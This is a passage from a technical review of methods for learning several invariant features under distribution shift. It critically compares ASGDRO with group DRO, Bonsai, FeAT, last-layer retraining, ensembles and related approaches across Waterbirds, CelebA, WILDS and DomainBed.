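ASAM by itself did no better than ERM on shape alone. This result fits poorly with Theorem 1, whose argument that the model uses features equally depends on ASAM's scaling and not on group DRO. The result doesn't contradict Springer and colleagues' probes, because those measured what the encoder contains, whereas H-CMNIST tests the network's own classifier.

The experiment also lacks a useful comparison with ASAM under reweighted sampling. Kim and colleagues used reweighted sampling for group DRO and ASGDRO, the two methods that use group labels, but not for ERM or ASAM. The training data for ASAM therefore had a strong correlation between box and class, which could have kept the network from learning shape. The missing comparison would show whether a flatter solution is enough once the box is less predictive of the class, or whether group DRO's changing weights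 are also necessary. Without it, the results suggest only that combining ASAM and group DRO works better than either method as tested.

Removing the colour can also affect a network in another way. A colourless digit looks different from every training image, and the network may treat the missing colour as evidence for one of the classes. For example, suppose a digit's shape adds 1 to the output if the digit is in class 1 and subtracts 1 if it is in class 0, while the missing colour always subtracts 2. The output is then negative for every digit, so the network assigns them all to class 0 and scores 50 per cent, although its output still depends on shape. Accuracy on colourless digits is the right measure of robustness, but it may understate how much the network has learned about shape. Reporting the accuracy for each class would help to distinguish the two problems.

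### Worst-group accuracy

The remaining experiments remove no known invariant feature. Four of them test subpopulation shift on Waterbirds, CelebA, a version of Colored MNIST in which colour is spurious, and CivilComments, a set of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not. In CivilComments, the spurious features are mentions of groups such as Muslims or women. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with the spreads from Kim and colleagues' supplement.

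| Method | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 63.7 ± 1.9 | 47.8 ± 3.7 | 56.0 ± 3.6 |
| ASAM | 34.1 ± 1.2 | 72.4 ± 0.4 | 46.5 ± 10.3 | 58.9 ± 1.7 |
| Group DRO | 68.6 ± 0.8 | 90.6 ± 1.1 | 87.2 ± 1.6 | 70.0 ± 2.0 |
| LISA | 73.3 ± 0.2 | 89.2 ± 0.6 | 89.3 ± 1.1 | 72.6 ± 0.1 |
| PDE | – | 90.3 ± 0.3 | 91.0 ± 0.4 | 71.5 ± 0.5 |
| ASGDRO | 74.2 ± 0.0 | 91.4 ± 0.1 | 91.0 ± 0.5 | 71.8 ± 0.4 |

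LISA trains on blends of selected pairs of examples, and PDE expands the training data in stages. Kim and colleagues include PDE only in the supplement, where it ties with ASGDRO on CelebA. LISA does better than ASGDRO on CivilComments. On Colored MNIST, wrong labels limit even a perfect shape-based classifier to 75 per cent accuracy, so ASGDRO can barely improve on its result.

Kim and colleagues ran ASAM and ASGDRO themselves but took the other scores from earlier papers, so small differences are hard to interpret. In Sagawa and colleagues' original experiments, for example, tuned group DRO reached 91.4 per cent on Waterbirds and 88.9 per cent on CelebA. ASGDRO matches that Waterbirds score and exceeds the CelebA score by 2.1 points.

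Tuning may explain some of what remains. In the preprint, Kim and colleagues tried four radii and reported worst-group accuracies of 91.0 per cent on Waterbirds, 90.0 on CelebA and 71.4 on CivilComments. For the CVPR version, they tried seven radii and widened the search over two other settings, and these scores rose by 0.4 to 1.0 points. The ranges they list for Waterbirds allow 1,512 combinations, but they do not say that they tried every one.

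Even a clear gain on these datasets would be only indirect evidence about missing features. Waterbirds changes how often each kind of bird appears on each background, but it doesn't hide the feet, beak or tail. A network can improve on waterbirds in front of a forest by giving the forest less weight while still relying on the same part of the bird. Some photographs probably do hide a bird's feet, but the benchmark has no separate score for them. Kim and colleagues take these results as support for their claim that learning several invariant features makes a model more robust, but they would also expect better worst-group accuracy if ASGDRO only made group DRO less likely to overfit the small groups.

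### WILDS

Kim and colleagues compared ASGDRO with ERM, group DRO and IRM on five WILDS datasets. They also tested versions of these methods starting from encoders trained with Bonsai or FeAT to extract richer features. The table shows ASGDRO, ERM, group DRO and the best of the other entries on each dataset.

| Dataset and score | ERM | Group DRO | Best other entry | ASGDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
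| Camelyon17 (tissue slides), average | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 68.4 ± 7.3 | 80.4 ± 3.3 | 81.0 ± 3.8 |
| CivilComments, worst group | 56.0 ± 3.6 | 70.0 ± 2.0 | 71.3 ± 0.5 | 71.8 ± 0.4 |
| FMoW (satellite images), worst region | 32.3 ± 1.3 | 30.8 ± 0.8 | 34.0 ± 0.7 | 35.0 ± 0.3 |
| Amazon (product reviews), 10th-percentile reviewer | 53.8 ± 0.8 | 53.3 ± 0.0 | 52.9 ± 0.6 | 54.5 ± 0.5 |
| RxRx1 (cell images), average | 29.9 ± 0.4 | 23.0 ± 0.3 | 30.7 ± 0.4 | 32.2 ± 0.2 |

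ASGDRO has the highest mean on all five, which is unlikely to be a coincidence if the comparisons are fair, but most of its leads are small. On Camelyon17 it leads the next best entry by 0.6 points, far less than the spread of either method. Its clearest lead is on RxRx1, where it is 1.5 points ahead of the best alternative and 9.2 points ahead of group DRO. Starting group DRO from a network already trained on the dataset with ERM raises its score from 23.0 to 30.0 per cent, which closes most of the 9.2-point gap.

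Kim and colleagues argue that their method beats those with richer encoders because it uses diverse features in the final prediction, rather than only representing them. This may be right, but the tests do not measure which features any of the models use. New hospitals, regions and reviewers differ in many ways at once, so a model can adapt better to them for reasons unrelated to missing features.

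### DomainBed

DomainBed combines five image datasets, each with several domains. In PACS, for example, the domains are photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. A method trains on all but one of a dataset's domains, and its score is the accuracy on the domain left out, averaged over every choice of that domain.

Kim and colleagues report an average of 65.9 per cent for ASGDRO, compared with 63.3 for ERM and 60.7 for group DRO. This is the highest score in their comparison among methods without DPLCLIP. They state that these ASGDRO runs follow the set-up of *Sharpness-Aware Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2023), which introduced SAGM, a version of SAM with an added gradient-matching term. But their comparison leaves out SAGM. It also leaves out the weight-averaging method SWAD, although *SWAD* (2021) reported better results than earlier methods on five domain-generalisation benchmarks.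 Song and colleagues list the published scores of both methods alongside those of their own DGSAM, and the table gives these scores in per cent.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 85.8 | 79.4 | 69.6 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 64.5 |
| ASGDRO | 86.7 | 80.0 | 69.2 | 48.8 | 44.9 | 65.9 |
| SAGM | 86.6 | 80.0 | 70.1 | 48.8 | 45.0 | 66.1 |
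| SWAD | 88.1 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 46.5 | 66.9 |
| DGSAM | 88.5 | 81.4 | 70.8 | 49.9 | 45.5 | 67.2 |
| DGSAM + SWAD | 88.7 | 80.9 | 71.4 | 51.1 | 47.1 | 67.8 |

SAGM is the closest match in protocol, and ASGDRO is level with it except on OfficeHome, where ASGDRO is 0.9 points behind. The 0.2-point difference in their averages is too small to matter, because ERM's published average differs by 0.5 points between two papers: it is 63.3 in Kim and colleagues' comparison and 63.8 in Song and colleagues'.

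Song and colleagues based DGSAM's search space, number of training steps and checkpoint frequency on SAGM's, and chose models using validation data from the training domains. It is therefore reasonable to compare DGSAM with ASGDRO, which it beats by 1.3 points, though Kim and colleagues give no error bars for these ASGDRO runs. Song and colleagues call comparing DGSAM with SWAD "not entirely fair", because SWAD averages many models from one training run and DGSAM is a single optimiser. The same objection applies to comparing SWAD with ASGDRO.

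ASGDRO therefore did not have the best published DomainBed average, even in 2023. DGSAM's higher score also shows that a method can do well on this benchmark without group DRO's emphasis on the worst domain or any claim to use more features.

### Two ways of choosing the model

Kim and colleagues also added ASGDRO to DPLCLIP, which adapts the pretrained image-and-text model CLIP to new domains by learning prompts. They report results with settings chosen in two ways. One uses validation data from the training domains, as someone without access to the test domain would have to do. The other uses data from the test domain itself, which makes the results optimistic.

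| Method | Average, chosen on training domains | Average, chosen on test domain | TerraIncognita, chosen on training domains | TerraIncognita, chosen on test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPLCLIP | 72.6 | 74.6 | 45.4 | 50.9 |
| DPLCLIP + group DRO | 72.9 | 74.8 | 46.0 | 51.2 |
| DPLCLIP + ASGDRO | 74.0 | 75.1 | 48.9 | 50.8 |

ASGDRO leads group DRO by 1.1 points under the realistic rule, but by only about a third of a point under the optimistic rule, which uses the test domain to choose the model. About half of the 1.1 points comes from TerraIncognita, a set of camera-trap photographs, where ASGDRO's lead disappears under the optimistic rule. ASGDRO seems mainly to make it easier to pick a good model without seeing the test domain. That is useful in practice, but it doesn't suggest that the best ASGDRO model has learned features that the best group DRO model lacks.

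A few of the domains do remove features, though not in a controlled way. A sketch of an elephant has no grey skin, so a model that learned the colour from photographs and paintings must rely on the outline. If ASGDRO helped with missing features, we might expect a larger gain on such domains. With settings chosen on the training domains, it scored 91.0 ± 0.5 per cent on the PACS sketches, against 90.5 ± 0.5 for DPLCLIP alone and 88.6 ± 1.4 for group DRO. On the DomainNet sketches it scored 66.5, against 66.6 and 65.0. On DomainNet's quick drawings, which are even less detailed, it scored 16.4, against 14.6 and 15.3. But when the settings were chosen using the test domain, all three methods scored between 16.5 and 16.7 on the quick drawings.

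These results show little benefit where colour and texture are missing. They are also a weak test, because sketches differ from photographs in other ways too, and CLIP had learned a great deal about images before this training began.

### Do heat maps show which features the network uses?

Kim and colleagues look for evidence about individual features using Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions of an image that contribute to a network's prediction. It weights the maps from a late convolutional layer by how strongly each affects the score for a class, then adds them up. In the Waterbirds images they show, ERM and ASAM often highlight the background, while group DRO highlights part of the bird. ASGDRO usually highlights more of the bird and less of the background. They report a similar pattern on CelebA, where the invariant feature is hair colour.

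The maps fit the claim that ASGDRO uses more of the bird, but they are selected examples. Kim and colleagues do not measure how much of each bird a method highlights, or how often, across the test set. The maps are also coarse, because a standard ResNet-50 reduces an image to a 7 × 7 grid by its last convolutional layer, and a small beak may fit inside a single cell.

Even a perfect map would not show what happens when a feature is missing. A map could highlight the feet, beak and tail whether the network needs all three to recognise a waterbird or only one of them. Distinguishing these cases would require covering each feature in turn and recording how the predictions change.

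### Does a flatter minimum explain the results?

Kim and colleagues also measured the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. The table adds to the minority-group figures for Waterbirds given earlier.

| Method | Majority groups | Minority groups | Minority ÷ majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 990 | 4,894 | 4.9 |
| ASAM | 972 | 5,475 | 5.6 |
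| Group DRO | 131 | 447 | 3.4 |
| ASGDRO | 107 | 342 | 3.2 |

On Waterbirds, ASGDRO has the lowest curvature in both sets of groups, as intended, but the imbalance between the groups is almost the same as under group DRO. The evidence on CelebA is better. Kim and colleagues found that ASGDRO's curvature was lower than group DRO's in all four groups and fairly uniform across them, while group DRO's was especially high in two.

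The ASAM results raise doubts about the curvature measure, because ASAM is supposed to find flat minima but has higher minority-group curvature than ERM. This may be because the ordinary Hessian ignores the scaling that ASAM uses. The strength of the weight penalty can also affect curvature, and Kim and colleagues searched over strengths that differed by a factor of 10,000 on Waterbirds. They do not report which strengths the measured networks used, so some of the differences in curvature may come from the penalty rather than the method.

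No experiment connects the curvature to missing features. H-CMNIST is the obvious dataset for testing the connection, because it already measures accuracy on shape alone, but Kim and colleagues report curvature only for Waterbirds and CelebA. ASGDRO's results on H-CMNIST varied widely between runs, so a simple check would be whether the runs with lower curvature were also more accurate without colour.

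### Costs and missing replications

Kim and colleagues list the computation needed for training as one limitation. Like SAM, ASGDRO needs two forward and two backward passes for every update, even with the shared uphill step they used in all these experiments. They suggest that faster versions of SAM could reduce this computation. Song and colleagues report that an update on PACS took about 0.11 seconds with ERM, 0.22 with SAM and 0.17 with DGSAM.

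The other limitation they list is the one mentioned earlier, that a real-world benchmark for sufficient invariant learning has still to be built.

As of October 2026, no later study appears to have independently replicated the H-CMNIST result, compared ASGDRO with newer methods, or run a similar feature-removal test on it. Song and colleagues' 2025 comparison includes 20 other methods but not ASGDRO. Kim and colleagues' CVPR paper repeats the H-CMNIST scores from the preprint without new runs, so the direct evidence is still three runs per method by the team that designed both ASGDRO and the dataset.

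## What other ways are there to learn several invariant features?

ASGDRO is meant to learn several features and use them in a single training run. Other methods, including Bonsai and FeAT, first train an encoder to represent as many useful features as possible, then fit a classifier that chooses among them. Bonsai and FeAT provided richer starting encoders in the WILDS comparison.

### Bonsai

Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou developed Bonsai because IRM and similar methods are hard to train (*Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, 2022). All nine such methods they tested on Colored MNIST failed when training started from random weights. Starting with some ordinary training helped, but too much could lower accuracy by more than 20 points. The methods' penalties were also too weak to preserve a good solution. When six of the methods started from a network that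 had learned only the digits' shapes, training made it rely more on colour.

Bonsai builds the encoder first:

1. Train a network on all the data with ERM, and stop when validation data show overfitting.
2. Put the training examples it classifies correctly in one group and its mistakes in another.
3. Train a new network from random weights to minimise the loss on the worst group.
4. Split the training set again by the new network's mistakes, add these groups to the list, and repeat step 3 for a chosen number of rounds.
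5. Train a final encoder with one last layer for each earlier network, so that each layer reproduces that network's predictions.
6. Discard those last layers and train the intended classifier on the encoder, with IRM or another method.

On Colored MNIST, the first network relies mainly on colour, so most of its mistakes are digits whose colour disagrees with the label. Colour is then right for nearly every example in one group and wrong for nearly every example in the other, so a second network that used colour would have a high worst-group loss. Shape agrees with the label for about 75 per cent of the examples in each group, so the second network learns shape.

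IRMv1 reached 69.9 per cent test accuracy on a frozen Bonsai encoder, compared with 54.0 from random weights and 68.9 after the best amount of ordinary training. A network trained without colour reached 72.1. Zhang and colleagues chose the settings using test data, as is common for this dataset. The gain was larger on the Camelyon17 tissue slides, where they chose settings using held-out images from the training hospitals. ERM scored 66.6 ± 9.8 per cent, while a classifier trained by ERM on a frozen two-round Bonsai encoder scored 78.2 ± 2.6. The networks from the two rounds scored only 66.6 and 73.2 alone, so combining their features helped.

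A third round made the results worse. The network from that round scored 61.8 per cent on its own, and adding its features to the encoder lowered the final score from 78.2 to 72.9. The encoder has a fixed size, so weak features take space from stronger ones.

Bonsai keeps the features from every round, which is an advantage over methods that look only for the second-easiest feature. Zhang and colleagues compared it with one of these, PI, on a version of Colored MNIST where shape predicts the label better than colour does. PI's accuracy was 70.9 per cent on the original dataset but 51.0 on this version, where IRMv1 on a Bonsai encoder reached 80.3.

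However, Bonsai depends on the first network making mistakes. If that network classifies every training and validation image correctly, there is no second group to learn from. Zhang and colleagues say that further rounds are unnecessary in this case, because the features are already invariant and perfectly predictive. The bird's feet are such a feature, so Bonsai, like Just Train Twice, would learn nothing about the beak or tail. The same could happen on H-CMNIST, where colour alone determines every label.

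### FeAT

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give a theoretical reason for enriching the encoder before applying an invariance penalty. They analyse a two-layer network whose inputs contain one invariant and one spurious feature. If training starts from small random weights with a strong IRMv1 penalty, the network learns almost nothing about either feature. If ERM has already learned both, the next IRMv1 step strengthens the invariant feature and weakens the spurious one. But if ERM has barely learned the invariant feature, that step weakens it further. In this model, IRMv1 can select among the features ERM has learned but does not learn new ones. The results about starting from ERM assume linear units and cover only a single step, so they support this mechanism but don't prove that deep networks behave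 the same way.

Their method, Feature Augmented Training (FeAT), keeps one encoder φ and gives it a new last layer wₖ in each round k. It minimises

maxᵢ L(wₖ∘φ; Aᵢ) + λ · Σᵢ L(wᵢ∘φ; Rᵢ)

where L is the average loss on a set of examples. A₀ is the whole training set, and for later rounds Aᵢ contains the examples the network got wrong after round i and Rᵢ those it got right. The maximum pushes the encoder to represent features that work on earlier mistakes. The sum keeps the old last layers accurate on the examples they already handled, so that the encoder does not lose the features they use. The final classifier averages the last layers. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues saved memory by storing only the latest sets and the latest old layer.

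Chen and colleagues also used a version of Colored MNIST where shape is the better predictor. On this version, IRMv1 scored 82.3 per cent with FeAT's encoder, 76.7 with Bonsai's and 73.8 with ERM's, compared with 86.6 for a network trained without colour. On the standard version, FeAT and Bonsai both scored about 70 per cent. After a third round of FeAT on the standard version, test accuracy fell from 70.6 to 10.1 per cent, and accuracy on the examples FeAT was supposed to retain fell from 88.1 to 43.8. Chen and colleagues use accuracy on the retained examples as a signal to stop.

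On Camelyon17, group DRO reached 80.4 ± 3.3 per cent with FeAT's encoder, 76.1 ± 6.5 with ERM's and 72.8 ± 5.4 with Bonsai's. These spreads are too wide to rank the encoders firmly, and Zhang and colleagues had reported higher scores for frozen Bonsai encoders.

FeAT shares Bonsai's main limitation. If the model classifies every training image correctly in the first round, A₁ is empty, and the new last layer can use the feet again.

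FeAT's encoder may also not be much richer than ERM's. To measure what each encoder had learned about the invariant features, Chen and colleagues fitted new last layers on data without the spurious correlation. On CivilComments, the worst-group accuracies were 77.3 per cent for ERM, 77.1 for Bonsai and 77.3 for FeAT. On the satellite images they were 42.0, 43.3 and 43.5. Yet with a classifier trained by ERM on the usual CivilComments training data, FeAT's encoder gave 68.1 per cent and ERM's gave 55.5. FeAT may therefore help more by making useful features easier for a classifier to pick out than by adding features that ERM missed.

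### Retraining only the last layer

If ordinary training already produces a good encoder, one can keep it and replace only the classifier. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, call this deep feature reweighting (DFR). They train a network with ERM, then replace its last layer with one fitted by logistic regression on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from every group. To use more of the held-out data, they repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

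On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent, slightly above the 91.4 published for group DRO. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9 to 88.3 per cent, slightly below the 88.9 for group DRO. The encoder did not change, so it must already have contained the information needed to recognise birds on unusual backgrounds.

Kirichenko and colleagues showed this more directly by removing the background. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different backgrounds, then tested them on the original images and on the same birds on a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

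| Training images | Original test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the birds on their usual background | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% on their usual background | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| All on their usual background | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| All on grey | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network in the third row was trained without any images of birds on the wrong background. It did badly on such images, but when the background was removed it recognised the birds almost as well as a network trained on birds alone. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's output for a full image was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird and the background separately. The network had therefore learned about the birds, but in the mismatched images the background had more influence on its output.

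This test also removes a feature, but it removes the spurious one. The networks had also been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and may have learned much about birds there. To check networks without pretraining, Kirichenko and colleagues used stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues. When the easy digit agreed with the label in 95 or 99 per cent of training images, a new last layer recovered the harder feature almost as well as a network trained on that feature alone. At 100 per cent, this still worked well when the other half of the image showed clothing or a harder pair of digits, but much less well when it showed photographs of cars and trucks. An encoder can therefore neglect a hard feature if an easy one always agrees with the label.

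Blanking out half of an image can mislead a network in the same way as removing the colour in H-CMNIST. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that a blank half looks more like a 1 than a 0, because a 0 usually has more white pixels. Fitting new last layers on the colourless digits would show whether ASGDRO improved the encoder or only the classifier.

To handle hidden features, the new layer needs balanced groups and also some images in which the feet are hidden and the beak or tail is visible.

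The choice of penalty also affects whether a classifier uses several invariant features. Kirichenko and colleagues penalise the absolute size of the weights, which encourages the classifier to drop features it does not need. Suppose two useful features have values of 2 and 1, and the output should be 1. The solution with the smallest penalty gives the first feature a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 0. A penalty on squared weights would instead give them weights of 0.4 and 0.2, so the second feature would contribute a fifth of the output. A penalty chosen to remove spurious features can therefore remove the spare features that a model needs when the main one is hidden.

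Changing which features a network uses sometimes requires training the encoder as well as the last layer. When shape and texture conflict, an ordinary ImageNet network classifies by shape in 21.4 per cent of cases. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0 per cent, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4 per cent.

### Joining separately trained networks

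Another way to get extra features is to train several networks and concatenate their encoders' outputs, so that a single last layer can use all of them. Zhang and Bottou compared such ensembles with larger single networks in 2023, in work that David Yunis describes in his thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*. A wide network and an ensemble of narrow ones with the same total number of parameters did about equally well on data like the training data, but the ensemble did substantially better when the researchers fitted a new last layer for a related task. Each training run therefore seems to miss some features that other runs find.

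Chance may not produce enough variety, since all of Shah and colleagues' separately trained networks relied on the same simple feature. Yunis tried to make each new network differ from the earlier ones. One method finds the three input directions to which each layer of a trained network responds most strongly. If V holds these directions as its columns, the next network replaces each gradient G with

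G(I − VVᵀ)

which removes the part of the update that lies along them. The same projection applies to the weights.

On MNIST-CIFAR, the first networks again used only the digit. After many rounds, the networks made errors in more than 70 per cent of cases when the photograph was swapped for one from the other class. Unlike Bonsai and FeAT, this method found the second feature even though every network fitted the training data almost perfectly. The later networks were less accurate on validation data because they had to rely on the photographs, which are harder to classify than the digits. Yunis also joined the middle layers of five networks and fitted a probe to recognise the car or truck. Its accuracy was 65.1 ± 0.5 per cent for early networks and 69.3 ± 3.9 for late ones, a gap of about one standard deviation.

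The method did not work on larger networks. Yunis trained ensembles on small ImageNet images, then fitted a new last layer for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a different dataset.

| Encoder | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| One network, four times as wide | 25.1 ± 0.6% |
| Ensemble with different random starts | 29.8 ± 0.4% |
| Ensemble with blocked directions | 30.4 ± 0.3% |
| Ensemble with a similarity penalty | 35.7 ± 0.3% |

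Two orthogonal directions can still respond to much the same thing. For example, one direction might have a first entry of 1 and a hundred entries of 0.1, and another might have a first entry of 1 and a hundred entries of −0.1. Their dot product is 1 − 100 × 0.01 = 0, but both respond equally strongly to the first input. A network can also learn the same features in a different order, with its units rearranged.

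The similarity penalty in the last row compares what the networks compute. Let X and Y hold two networks' activations for the same images, with one row per image and each column centred on zero. Their similarity, known as linear CKA, is

‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

which stays the same if a network rearranges its units. (The thesis prints XYᵀ in the numerator, but its description fits this version.) Each new network minimises its usual loss plus a multiple of its similarity to a randomly chosen earlier network, averaged over some middle layers. This beat the random ensemble by 5.9 points, though Yunis reports the best of several settings.

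The same idea gave no clear gain in language models. Yunis trained small models on children's stories and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia. The random ensemble had a loss of 7.68 ± 0.02, and versions of the similarity penalty gave losses from 7.69 to 7.72. Yunis also tried rewarding different predictions and giving more weight to words that an earlier model had got wrong or been unsure about. The best of these reached 7.65 ± 0.02, which is too close to the random ensemble's loss to count as an improvement.

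Under the penalty, the language models' internal activations became less similar but their gradients for predicting the next word did not, which may explain why the penalty failed. Similarly, a network in the bird example could learn a new way to represent the feet without learning anything about the beak. Rewarding different predictions has a separate problem, because a model can differ from the others by being wrong.

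### Removing channels during training

In *Learning domain-invariant features through channel-level sparsification for Out-Of Distribution Generalization*, Pei, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to get this variety within a single network. A small added network multiplies each channel of the encoder's output (each number passed to the classifier) by a value between 0 and 1. Training lowers this multiplier for channels that reveal the environment and favours channels that reveal the label. The method then sets each channel to zero with probability 0.2, so that the classifier cannot depend on any one of them.

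This resembles the earlier work on training with deleted inputs, and has the same weakness when many channels carry one feature. The training loss also penalises the total size of the multipliers, which favours using fewer channels and may discard spare features. Pei and colleagues report better results than existing methods on Camelyon17 and the camera-trap photographs, but neither dataset tests hidden features separately.

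### What each method needs

The methods need different information and change different parts of the network. The last column is about the bird example, where the feet already predict every training label.

| Method | Needs | Changes | Can it learn to use the beak as well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonsai | Several networks | Encoder | No, if the first network makes no mistakes |
| FeAT | Several rounds with one network | Encoder and last layer | No, if the first round leaves no mistakes |
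| Last-layer retraining | A small set with balanced groups | Last layer | Yes, if the encoder represents the beak and some images hide the feet |
| Random ensemble | Several networks and data for a joint last layer | Encoder and last layer | Only if some network happens to learn the beak |
| Ensemble with a similarity penalty | The same, with networks trained in sequence | Encoder and last layer | Possibly |
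| Channel removal | Environment labels | Encoder and last layer | Possibly, if separate channels carry the features |
| ASGDRO | Group or environment labels | Encoder and last layer | Possibly |

Bonsai and FeAT build their encoders without group labels, but if the next step uses a method such as IRM or group DRO, it still needs environment or group labels. An ensemble also needs suitable data to train its joint last layer. If every training image shows the feet, the layer may put little or no weight on a network that has learned the beak.

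The similarity penalty and last-layer retraining could complement each other. The penalty might produce an encoder that represents the beak, and retraining on some images with hidden feet could teach the classifier to use it. None of these studies tested that combination.

### Could extra features do harm?

The main objection to learning more features is that some will be invariant only in the training environments. Suppose each feature that looks invariant in training has a 5 per cent chance of misleading the model in a new hospital, independently of the others. A model with three features then has a 14 per cent chance of including at least one misleading feature, and a model with ten has a 40 per cent chance.

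Such features are common when there are few environments. Suppose 1,000 image properties have no real connection with the label, and each is equally likely to correlate positively or negatively with it in any given hospital. About 250 of them will have the same sign in all three training hospitals. With ten hospitals, only about two will. A method that keeps searching for new features has many chances to find one of these.

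Cheng and Li propose testing features by intervention instead of relying on invariance alone. They divide the encoder's output into segments. To see whether a segment is necessary, they replace it with the same segment from another image and check whether the prediction is still right. To see whether it is sufficient, they keep it and replace all the others. They prefer segments that pass both tests.

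These tests can reject spare features that would help when another is hidden. Suppose a classifier takes a majority vote of the feet, beak and tail, each in its own segment. Replacing the feet never changes the result, because the beak and tail outvote them, so the feet appear unnecessary. If the test keeps the feet and takes the beak and tail from another bird, that bird will be from the wrong class half of the time when the classes are equally common. Its beak and tail will then outvote the feet, so the feet seem no more sufficient than a guess. The feet would pass both tests if the classifier used only the feet. The tests also measure what the classifier uses on the training environments, so a feature that is stable only in those environments can pass them too.

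*Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) argues that a model can tolerate many spurious features if it uses each one weakly. The paper starts with WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of a pretrained model and a fine-tuned copy. On several altered versions of ImageNet, the averaged model correctly classified many images that both original models misclassified.

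Their example has three classes: dogs, cows and camels. In training, dogs are black and stand on a floor, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and camels are brown and stand on sand. One model uses the animal's shape and the background, while another uses its shape and fur. The test image shows a brown dog on grass.

| Model | Dog | Cow | Camel | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | Cow |
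| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | Camel |
| Average of the two | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Dog |

Both models are wrong, but they support different wrong classes and agree about the shape, so their average is right. (With only two classes, this could not happen. If both models gave the wrong class the higher output, so would their average.)

Lin and colleagues' theory allows any number of invariant and spurious features. In training, every feature matches the class. In the test data, each spurious feature matches the class with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes the value for a class chosen at random, so a larger p means a larger shift.

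A further calculation, not in the paper, shows how much the number of spurious features can matter. Suppose shape adds 0.4 to the right class, and n spurious features share a total weight of 0.6 equally. Suppose also that p = 1, so each spurious feature supports a random class.

| Spurious features | Error if they change independently | Error if they all change together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
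| 2 | 22.2% | 66.7% |
| 4 | 12.3% | 66.7% |
| 8 | 1.4% | 66.7% |

The benefit depends entirely on the features failing in different ways. In a new hospital, a different scanner could change colour, sharpness and contrast at once, and all three might then mislead the model in the same direction. Lin and colleagues' argument concerns random changes, not a worst case like this one. Group DRO does guard against such worst cases, but only among mixtures of its training groups.

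The models' outputs must also be on a similar scale. If the fur model in the example were three times as confident, its outputs would be 1.2, 0 and 1.8, and the average would favour the camel. Lin and colleagues found that fine-tuned models were often overconfident on shifted data. Reducing this overconfidence before averaging improved WiSE-FT by about 1.9 points across five altered versions of ImageNet.

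Their argument weakens the objection to learning more features. In the earlier example, where each feature has a 5 per cent risk of being misleading, three features are more likely than one to include a misleading feature. But if the model takes a majority vote between two classes, it fails only when at least two features are misleading, which has a 0.7 per cent chance. Hidden features reduce this protection. If only one of the three is visible, the model has to rely on it and the risk is again 5 per cent, though a model that had learned only a hidden feature would have to guess.
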